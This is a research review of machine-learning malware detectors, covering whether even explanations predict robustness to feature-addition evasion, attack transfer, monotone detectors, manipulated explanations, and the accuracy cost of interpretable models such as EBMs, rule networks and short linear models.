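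The study covers an RBF-kernel SVM and four linear classifiers (a linear SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression). It uses the Drebin data and a newer collection, Tesseract, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. The Tesseract malware is less clear-cut, since most of it was flagged by only 4 to 10 anti-virus scanners, compared with 30 to 35 for the Drebin malware.

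### FakeInstaller and Plankton

The FakeInstaller and Plankton apps from the section on gradients illustrate the idea. The attributions come from Gradient×Input.

| | FakeInstaller, RBF-kernel SVM | FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM | Plankton, RBF-kernel SVM | Plankton, Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attribution | 10.35% | 3.51% | 1.89% | 0.93% |
| E₁ | 0.462 | 0.730 | 0.607 | 0.631 |
| E₂ | 0.225 | 0.662 | 0.258 | 0.527 |
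| Additions needed to evade | clearly fewer than for Sec-SVM | 31 | 31 | 39 |

For the FakeInstaller app, Sec-SVM's ten largest attributions are between 3.39% and 3.51%, and evading it takes many more additions than evading the RBF-kernel SVM. For the Plankton app, the two detectors are closer in both E₁ and the number of additions. E₂ fits this pattern less well, because Sec-SVM's value is still twice the RBF-kernel SVM's.

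With Sec-SVM, the Plankton app has a less even explanation than the other app by both measures, yet it needs eight more additions to evade detection. This goes against the argument that a more even explanation means evasion is harder.

### Correlations across many apps

For each detector, the study then correlated evenness with robustness across the apps in each data set. The table gives the rank correlations for Gradient×Input, where 1 means the apps with the most even explanations are also the hardest to disguise.

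| Detector | Drebin, E₁ | Tesseract, E₁ | Tesseract, E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF-kernel SVM | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The RBF-kernel SVM shows the strongest correlation between how even an app's explanation is and how hard the app is to disguise. The Pearson correlation on the Drebin data is 0.80 with Gradient×Input and 0.89 with Integrated Gradients. With the plain gradient, it is 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, where apps with more even gradients were easier to disguise. For the linear detectors, the plain gradient is the same for every app, so no correlation can be calculated.

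The study's text reports p-values below 0.01 for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients in every case on Tesseract, but its table shows weaker results. For ridge regression, the Pearson correlation is 0.18 with E₁ and 0.10 with E₂, both labeled only p < 0.1. The linear SVM's rank correlation of 0.24 has the same label. With the 100 apps mentioned in the text, a correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.3, so even p < 0.1 would overstate the significance. On newer malware, the relationship is well supported for the RBF-kernel SVM but doubtful for some linear detectors.

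### Does evenness cause robustness?

Gradient×Input describes the strings that an app contains, but the attack only adds strings that the app lacks. The intuitive argument concerns removing the few features that a decision mostly depends on, which the experiment did not test.

To evade a linear detector, the best strings to add to an app are the absent ones with the most negative weights. Most malicious apps lack nearly all of these strings, so adding them lowers the apps' scores by nearly the same amount. Whether the detector still flags an app therefore depends mainly on the app's score before the attack. Evenness can then correlate with robustness only because apps with even explanations tend to start with higher scores.

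The number of strings in an app may produce such a correlation. According to the study, m was 1,000 for every app. Absent strings have an attribution of zero, so an app with n equally important strings would get an E₂ of n/1,000, and E₂ would largely reflect the number of strings. But the values printed for the two example apps fit m = 43 for FakeInstaller and about 204 for Plankton, presumably the number of strings in each. With m = 1,000, Sec-SVM's E₂ would be 0.03 for FakeInstaller and 0.11 for Plankton. This is the order expected from the argument, but only because the Plankton app has nearly five times as many strings. Comparing apps with similar scores and similar numbers of strings would show whether evenness adds anything.

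A detector with uneven explanations can still be fully robust to additions. Suppose a detector gives the permission SEND_SMS a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0, and flags any app that scores above 0.5. Its explanations are as uneven as possible, but adding strings to an app cannot lower its score. An attacker could still evade the detector by removing the permission.

Sec-SVM is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations, because it involved changing the weights and then measuring the result. But Sec-SVM also bounds the negative weights, so adding a single string can't lower the score by much. In the 2017 experiments, the bound was tighter for negative weights than for positive ones. Small negative weights may therefore explain Sec-SVM's resistance to additions better than evenly spread attributions do.

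The study did not test random forests. It leaves models without gradients to future work and suggests using a surrogate for them. Nobody has shown that the evenness of TreeSHAP values predicts a forest's robustness, and an exact search for the smallest change that evades the forest measures robustness more directly.

### When the same changed file evades several detectors

Attackers often cannot inspect the detector they want to evade. They may prepare a file against a substitute model of their own, and the file may evade the real detector too. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when this happens. If the changes are small, both models are nearly linear around the file. The best change against the substitute then follows the substitute's gradient ĝ, and its effect on the real detector depends on that detector's gradient g through

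cos(ĝ, g) = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

A cosine of 1 means the change works as well as one designed for the real detector, and a cosine of 0 means it has no effect. The cosine compares gradients of the loss, which for a malicious file is the negative score, so it also measures how similar the two models' plain-gradient explanations are.

In experiments with handwritten digits and the Drebin data, the more closely the gradients of the substitute and the real detector aligned, the more similar the changes made to evade each one were. The size of the real detector's gradient also mattered, since among models of the same type, those that training had kept smoother had smaller gradients and were harder to evade. On the digits, substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so keeping a model secret is weak protection.

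Similar Gradient×Input explanations are a less reliable sign of a shared weakness than similar gradients. In the three-feature example, the RBF-kernel SVM's gradient is (0.368, 0, −0.368) for SMS, NET and LAUNCH. Suppose two linear detectors have weights (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 0). For an app with SMS and NET but not LAUNCH, Gradient×Input gives SMS 100% in all three models. But the cosine similarity between the SVM's gradient and the linear detector's is 1 for the first detector and 0.71 for the second. Adding LAUNCH to the app lowers the scores of the SVM and the first linear detector but doesn't change the score of the second.

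Melis and colleagues obtained similar feature lists for the linear SVM and the random forest. These lists leave out features that are absent from the sample being explained, so they cannot show whether adding the same features would evade both detectors.

*Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) studies models that detect whether two pieces of compiled code are similar. It found that changes chosen with the help of explanations tended to also work against models of the same architecture, but were less effective against some others.

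In 2018, Demontis and colleagues added up to 30 features to Drebin malware to evade other models. They found random forests much more robust to these attacks than the other detectors. Their explanation is that so few changes are unlikely to affect all the trees. However, these attacks did not target the forests directly, as later ones did.

### Stronger attacks and detectors that ignore benign evidence

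Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (*More Is Never Less*, 2026) tested detectors on Google Play apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 new labels. Their attacks add up to 100 code fragments from benign apps to each malicious one. They used records of what each fragment adds to calculate the effect on the features. The strongest attack assumes full knowledge of the detector. The evasion column gives the share of detected malware that the detector classified as benign after this attack.

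| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.305 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.269 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100% |
| LightGBM | 0.381 | 100% |
| Linear SVM without negative weights | 0.236 | 0% |
| LightGBM that additions cannot lower | 0.239 | 0% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% |
| MalSets without its constraint | 0.481 | 96.5% |

Sec-SVM's evenly spread weights made no difference here. Even randomly chosen fragments evaded Sec-SVM slightly more often than they evaded the ordinary SVM (68.5% against 66.8%). A hundred fragments are a far larger change than the fifteen features of the 2017 test, so the two results are compatible. Spreading the weights raises the number of changes an attacker needs but does not stop an attacker who can make many.

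The detectors with 0% evasion are monotone, meaning that adding a feature can never lower the score. This design makes them resist these attacks regardless of how evenly their attributions are spread. However, it also prevents them from using benign features as evidence, which reduced LightGBM's F1 score by more than a third.

MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' detector, loses less. It converts each string into a list of numbers with a language model, so it can also use strings that did not occur in training. For each of 200 internal values, it keeps the largest number that any string in the app produces, so new strings can raise these values but never lower them. It then adds the values up with non-negative weights. The attacks did not remove features, and none of these guarantees covers removal.

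If a detector is monotone and the baseline is the empty app, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values cannot give any string a negative attribution. The explanation can therefore show an analyst which strings made an app look suspicious, but never that a string made it look benign.

Explanations helped to show why the attacks worked. Herzog and colleagues used the average gradient of the score with respect to each internal unit of a neural network trained on Drebin features to class the units as malicious or benign. Under attack, the share of apps in which a malicious unit was active fell from 28% to 13%, and the share for benign units rose from 18% to 29%. The added code had therefore both hidden the evidence of malware and outweighed it. In the version of MalSets without its constraint, the benign units became more active but the malicious units did not change. This suggested that the constraint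 was needed in the last step of the calculation.

#### Retraining and combining detectors

Training on apps that were changed to evade detection helps some detectors more than others. When Herzog and colleagues included these apps in the monthly training updates, evasion of the random forest fell from 100% to about 80%, but the forest's F1 score was still only 0.075. For DRMD, a detector based on reinforcement learning, evasion fell to 26%.

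*REPLICANT* (2026) finds that updating an attack-resistant detector with ordinary new labels restores the accuracy it lost as malware changed, but weakens its resistance to attacks. A designer therefore has to repeat the robustness tests after each update.

*DeepTrust* (2025) combines several neural networks that check an app in successive steps. Training against attacks made the networks more robust without reducing their performance. The combination was also more robust when the networks represented apps more differently. This fits the work on transfer, where a change that misleads one model is less likely to mislead another that responds to different features.

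### Explanations that help or deceive

An explanation that helps a designer find a weak point can also help an attacker find it. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* cites earlier work that used explanations to choose which features of a malicious file to change, and a defence that uses SHAP values to recognise changed inputs. One precaution is to show detailed attributions to the analysts who handle alerts but not to whoever submits a file. This offers limited protection, because an attacker can also explain a substitute model.

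Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the maker of a model can design it to produce misleading explanations that hide what it relies on. LIME and KernelSHAP compute explanations from the model's decisions on altered inputs, which often look so different from real data that a program can recognise them. The maker can therefore build a model that gives its true decisions on real inputs and harmless-looking ones on the altered inputs.

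Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants, crime rates and credit applicants to build models that decided purely by race or gender, yet the explanations could present an unrelated feature as decisive. The data sets do not concern malware, but the weakness is the same one that Mohseni and colleagues criticise in interventional SHAP. A vendor could use it to hide that a scanner relies on a shortcut, such as the market an app came from.

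An attacker who controls only the input may also be able to distort an explanation. The study of evenness cites work on images in which small changes to the input could alter the explanation arbitrarily while barely changing the model's output. In the worst case, a malicious file would evade the detector and produce an explanation that hides how it did so.

*SHLIME* (2025) aims to counter the kind of manipulation that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. Customers of a closed scanner can also compare its verdicts on real, working files that differ only in the suspected feature. Because these files are realistic, a model that behaves harmlessly only on unrealistic inputs will give its true verdicts on them.

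## Does a more accurate malware detector have to be less interpretable?

Because explanations can mislead, some researchers prefer detectors that need no separate explanation, such as a short list of weights or rules. Comparisons on the same data only partly support the usual objection that simple detectors miss more malware. Random forests and boosted trees have outperformed a linear SVM on recent Android apps, but a linear SVM has outperformed a neural network, and a linear detector with a few hundred features can perform nearly as well as one with a million.

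### The dispute

Melis and colleagues observed in 2018 that designers of Android malware detectors often use only linear models to keep the decisions interpretable. They developed their gradient explanations so that designers could use nonlinear models "to potentially increase accuracy without sacrificing interpretability". They did not establish that nonlinear models are more accurate. They compared the linear SVM, the RBF-kernel SVM and the random forest by their ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. They averaged the curves over five random splits of the Drebin data, but in the text they give no detection rates and do not state which detector did best.

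In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin disputes that accuracy requires complexity, at least for data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She also argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the reader cannot tell which. She therefore prefers an interpretable model wherever it is as accurate.

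The first part of this argument applies best to surrogates. TreeSHAP computes exact values from the forest itself instead of imitating it, but those values can still mislead someone who takes them as the answer to a different question. Mohseni and colleagues note that people often use SHAP attributions as evidence that a malware detector has learned the right thing, although some versions of SHAP assign importance to features the detector never uses.

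Even a linear detector can be hard to interpret. A linear model with a million weights shows exactly how it scored one app, but nobody can read it as a whole. Daoudi and colleagues had every weight of Drebin's linear SVM and examined its features, its explanations and its treatment of malware families, but they call their findings "somewhat inconclusive" and say the question of why the detector works is unresolved.

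### What 1% false alarms means when malware is rare

A fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed, because any detector can catch more malware by flagging more files. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on 2.6 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 94.48% of the malware.

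Half of the test files were malicious. The table applies the same two rates to 100,000 files with different shares of malware.

| Share of malware | Malware detected | False alarms | Alerts that are malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,240 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,448 | 900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 999 | 9% |

In the last row, an analyst must check about eleven alerts to find one malicious file. A perfect detection rate would add only six detections, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alarms. These differences are hard to see from accuracy, since a program that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate here, compared with 99.0% for the detector. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

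In 2014, Drebin's linear SVM also detected 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The match with LightGBM does not show that the two are equally good, because the files, labels and data splits all differed.

### Why random splits flatter a detector

Malware comes in families whose members share code. A random split usually puts members of the same family into both the training set and the test set, so the detector is tested on variants of malware it was trained on. In use, it also has to classify families that did not exist when it was trained. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android detectors were inflated, partly for this reason and partly because the data contained unrealistic proportions of malware.

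Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of that work, set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same months.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in the wild.

Their estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware range from 6% to 16%, and they used 10%. The third condition matters because the F1 score depends heavily on this share. A program that flags every app gets an F1 score of 0.95 if 90% of the apps are malicious, but only 0.18 if 10% are.

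Kan and colleagues tested Drebin's linear SVM and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. In the time-ordered tests, they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on the later apps without retraining.

| Test | Malware in training set | Malware in test set | F1, linear SVM | F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random splits | 90% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
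| random splits | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| time-ordered | 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| time-ordered | 90% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The linear SVM's score in the third row is half its score in the first, although the learning algorithm is the same. The more complex detector had no advantage with random splits and fell further behind in the realistic test. However, the linear SVM's lead disappears when most of the training apps are malicious.

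The choice of features may also have helped the linear SVM, because both detectors used the 10,000 features with the largest weights in a linear SVM trained on the 2014 apps. The benefit was probably small, since the neural network did about as well with these features as with all of them. In the team's 2018 experiments, deep learning had instead held up better over time, which is one reason they repeated the comparison on more data.

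Even in a time-ordered test, a detector's score depends on how researchers collected the apps. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two Android data sets that both cover 2014 to 2018 and meet the conditions above. All five consistently scored higher on one of the data sets. At least 15 scanners had flagged each malicious app in that data set, compared with at least 4 in the other, and clear-cut malware may be easier to detect. The data sets also differed in which markets the apps came from and how the apps were dated. Scores from different data sets are therefore weak evidence of whether a complex detector is more accurate than a simple one.

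Chow and colleagues also warn of "temporal luck", where a single split into training and test periods happens to suit a detector. HCC, a neural network, was the best of their five detectors, which included Drebin's linear SVM. HCC also learns from the names of malware families, which the linear SVM does not use, so its lead may come from these labels rather than its nonlinearity.

### Linear and tree-based detectors on recent data

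The clearest recent evidence for nonlinear detectors comes from Herzog and colleagues' evasion study of Google Play apps. In its time-ordered test, the random forest and LightGBM had F1 scores of about 0.38 before any attack, compared with about 0.31 for the linear SVM. All three models used the same 10,000 features, again chosen by the weights of a linear SVM, which makes the tree models' lead more convincing.

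So in the comparison with a neural network, the advantage of complex models disappeared under time-ordered testing, but tree ensembles did have an advantage in this later test. None of these time-ordered comparisons includes an RBF-kernel SVM. Fan and colleagues' results show only that such an SVM was somewhat less accurate than a random forest on their data.

All the scores on the Google Play apps are low, only partly because of the model. In the data of Herzog and colleagues, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year. Most of these are probably names that only a few apps contain, since the list of 10,000 features covers about the same share of a typical app's strings in both periods, 28% in the training year and 27% later. A detector that uses this list, linear or not, ignores nearly three quarters of a typical app's strings, so no explanation of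 its decision can mention them.

EMBER2024 cannot show whether a more accurate detector for Windows programs has to be less interpretable, because Joyce and colleagues trained only LightGBM models. Their main detector has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, so its score is the sum of 500 leaf values chosen from as many as 32,000. A linear or additive model trained on the same files would show how much of the 94.48% depends on this complexity.

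Their results do show that complex models have not solved malware detection. They set aside 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal initially detected. LightGBM's AUC, the area under its ROC curve, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.954 on these files.

For families missing from the training data, the reported area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.899. Part of this fall occurred because malware was scarce, not because the new families were hard to detect. There were only 2,709 files from new families and 303,000 benign ones, and precision drops as malware becomes rarer.

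### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight of a linear model by a curve:

score = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

A plot of each fⱼ shows what a given value of the feature contributes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), learns these curves by boosting. It trains on one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so the order of the features does not matter. It can also add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of features. Its designers aimed for accuracy comparable to random forests and boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says it reached that level, though not specifically for malware.

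With Drebin features, the curves bring no benefit. A zero-or-one feature has only two values, so its curve has two points, and

fⱼ(xⱼ) = fⱼ(0) + (fⱼ(1) − fⱼ(0)) · xⱼ

This is a constant plus a weight times the feature. An EBM without pairs is therefore a linear model trained differently, and only adding pairs lets it express more than a linear model can.

Suppose that an app is malicious if it has exactly one of the features SMS and NET. In an additive model without pairs, the scores of the four possible apps always satisfy

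score(SMS only) + score(NET only) = score(neither) + score(both)

The rule requires both scores on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be below it, which is impossible. Adding one pair term solves the problem, and an analyst can read that term as a table with four entries.

The 2,568 features of EMBER2024 form 3.3 million possible pairs, and a million Drebin features form 500 billion, so the model can include only a small selection of them. Lin and Chang also note that interactions make additive models harder to interpret.

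The curves are useful for Windows detectors, which use many numerical features, such as file size and entropy. A curve can treat both very low and very high values as suspicious, which a single weight cannot do. *Explainable Boosting Classifier for Malware Detection and Local Explanation* (de Mello, Lemos and Simoni) trained an EBM on 20,000 Windows programs collected from January to March 2022 and tested it on newer ones. It detected 98% of the malware and raised false alarms on 3% of the benign files. Together with its precision of 0.80 on malware, these rates imply that about one test file in nine was malicious.

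This is a respectable result for a time-ordered test, but the test covers only a few weeks, and a false-alarm rate of 3% is too high for most uses. de Mello and colleagues did not train a forest or boosted trees on the same files, so we don't know how much accuracy the EBM loses, if any. They already planned to combine the EBM with tree models that are not interpretable.

### Rules

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the verdict. Lin and Chang describe such rules as easy to read but poor at expressing gradual relationships, and the rules usually need categorical features. Decision trees are similar, but their weakness is that the number of leaves grows quickly with depth.

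*Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) tries to get rules from a more powerful model. A Logic Explained Network (LEN) is a neural network whose inputs are true-or-false statements about a file. For each file it flags, it provides a rule that joins the relevant statements with "and". One rule describes a program that has a section with high entropy, is not a DLL (a shared library) and contains no debugging information. To describe a whole class, the method selects some of these rules and joins them with "or".

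The table compares LENs with two black boxes on the original EMBER data from 2018.

| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 95.0% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.95 | 94% | 4.8% |
| LEN, 10 features | 0.801 | 84.8% | 24.5% |
| LEN, 100 features | 0.921 | 93.1% | 9.0% |
| LEN, 500 features | 0.923 | 92.3% | 7.8% |
| LEN, all features | 0.870 | 85.7% | 11.8% |

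Anthony and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.05% for LightGBM, but its accuracy and detection rate imply the 7.8% in the table if the test set had equal numbers of both classes, as EMBER does. At a 7.8% false-alarm rate, LightGBM missed 5.0% of the malware and the LEN with 500 features missed 7.7%, about one and a half times as much. This difference is only a rough estimate of how much detection is lost by using rules, because the figures for the black boxes come from other papers and the LENs used a simplified version of the features. All of these false-alarm rates are far too high for practical use. If one file in ten were malicious, more than four alerts in ten would be false for either detector.

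Going from 10 to 100 features raised the LEN's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the next 400 added almost nothing. Using all the features lowered its accuracy, perhaps because converting so many of them to true-or-false statements introduced noise.

It is also doubtful whether a LEN is interpretable in Rudin's sense, because the scores in the table belong to the network and the rules only approximate it. Anthony and colleagues measured the rules' fidelity to the network, as one does for a surrogate. When they kept the most frequent rules without further selection, the combined rule predicted best but was too long to understand. Their new selection method gave shorter rules with better fidelity than the standard selection.

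Models made only of readable rules had mixed results. Four methods that learn logical descriptions of malware reached accuracies of 0.62 to 0.72 on 5,000 files, compared with 0.87 for the LEN. But one ordinary decision tree, trained on 200 selected features of several hundred thousand files, did about as well as the LEN. A readable type of model can therefore compete with enough data and good features, although such a tree may be too large to follow.

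### How much a short linear model loses

When Daoudi and colleagues reduced Drebin to the features most informative about whether an app is malware, the F1 score fell by no more than about 0.01. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one score, but one can calculate the false-alarm rates separately from the published precision and recall and the size of the test sets.

| Apps from | Features | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
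|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 389,957 | 93.3% | 0.20% |
| 2010–2012 | 296 | 89.4% | 0.09% |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 91.8% | 0.35% |
| 2017 | 241 | 89.2% | 0.30% |
| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 92.4% | 0.39% |
| 2018 | 1,183 | 92.0% | 0.38% |
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 97.4% | 0.15% |
| 2019 | 73 | 96.9% | 0.23% |

The short detectors from the first three periods miss more malware than the full detectors but raise fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed malware. In 2019, the short detector both misses more malware and raises more false alarms. Its F1 score is only 0.007 lower, but it raises about 79 false alarms on the roughly 35,000 benign test apps, compared with about 54 for the full detector.

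These numbers make the short detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the splits were random and Daoudi and colleagues apparently used the same test apps to decide when to stop adding features. But the full detectors gained little from their size. On three of the four data sets, performance dropped after a certain number of features, and it sometimes took up to a million more features to recover and improve marginally.

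A list of 73 weights fits on two pages, and an auditor can check every entry. This answers the doubt about linear models with a million features, because a much shorter list keeps most of their accuracy. The auditor may also find that the detector is worse than its score suggests. A shortcut, such as relying on the absence of getSystemService() calls in the 2019 malware, would be easier to notice among 73 weights than among 1.2 million.

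### What analysts gain

Interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that analysts may not need an interpretable model. Most participants expected a list of the most important features to help, and a random forest with TreeSHAP can provide one, as can a linear SVM or an EBM. The advantage of the two simpler models is that their list follows directly from the formula for the score.

Anthony and colleagues showed rules from their detector to a cybersecurity expert, who found that every rule gave a meaningful reason for calling a file malware. For example, high entropy suggests packed code, and malware usually lacks a digital signature. But this is one expert's opinion of a few examples, and the expert did not use the rules to judge any files. A reason can also look sensible when the detector has learned a shortcut, as with the call getDeviceId().

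de Mello and colleagues found that even the explanations of an EBM take time to understand and require a cybersecurity specialist. If the curves count a feature towards malicious, the file may be malware, but it may also be a harmless program that behaves similarly, such as one that encrypts files. The training label may have been wrong, or the model may have fitted the training data too closely. A readable model shows which features raised the score, and the specialist still has to find out which of these cases applies. They nevertheless consider the most relevant features a good hint about where to look in a file.

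None of these studies measured whether explanations help analysts reach correct verdicts or reach them faster. In the example with one malicious file in a thousand, an analyst who needs ten minutes for each of the 999 false alarms would spend 167 hours on them. An explanation that halves this time would save 83 hours, more than any small improvement in the detection rate could save. But an explanation that leads analysts to dismiss five of the 94 real detections would do as much harm as a fall in the detection rate from 94% to 89%.

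Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by giving analysts the same alerts with randomly assigned displays: the score alone, the score with TreeSHAP values from a forest, or the score with the contributions from a short linear model or an EBM. The files would need known labels and should include false alarms and files that the model classified using shortcuts. Recording the analysts' verdicts and how long they took would show whether an interpretable model helps them more than a black box with explanations, and whether the benefit makes up for any malware the interpretable model misses.
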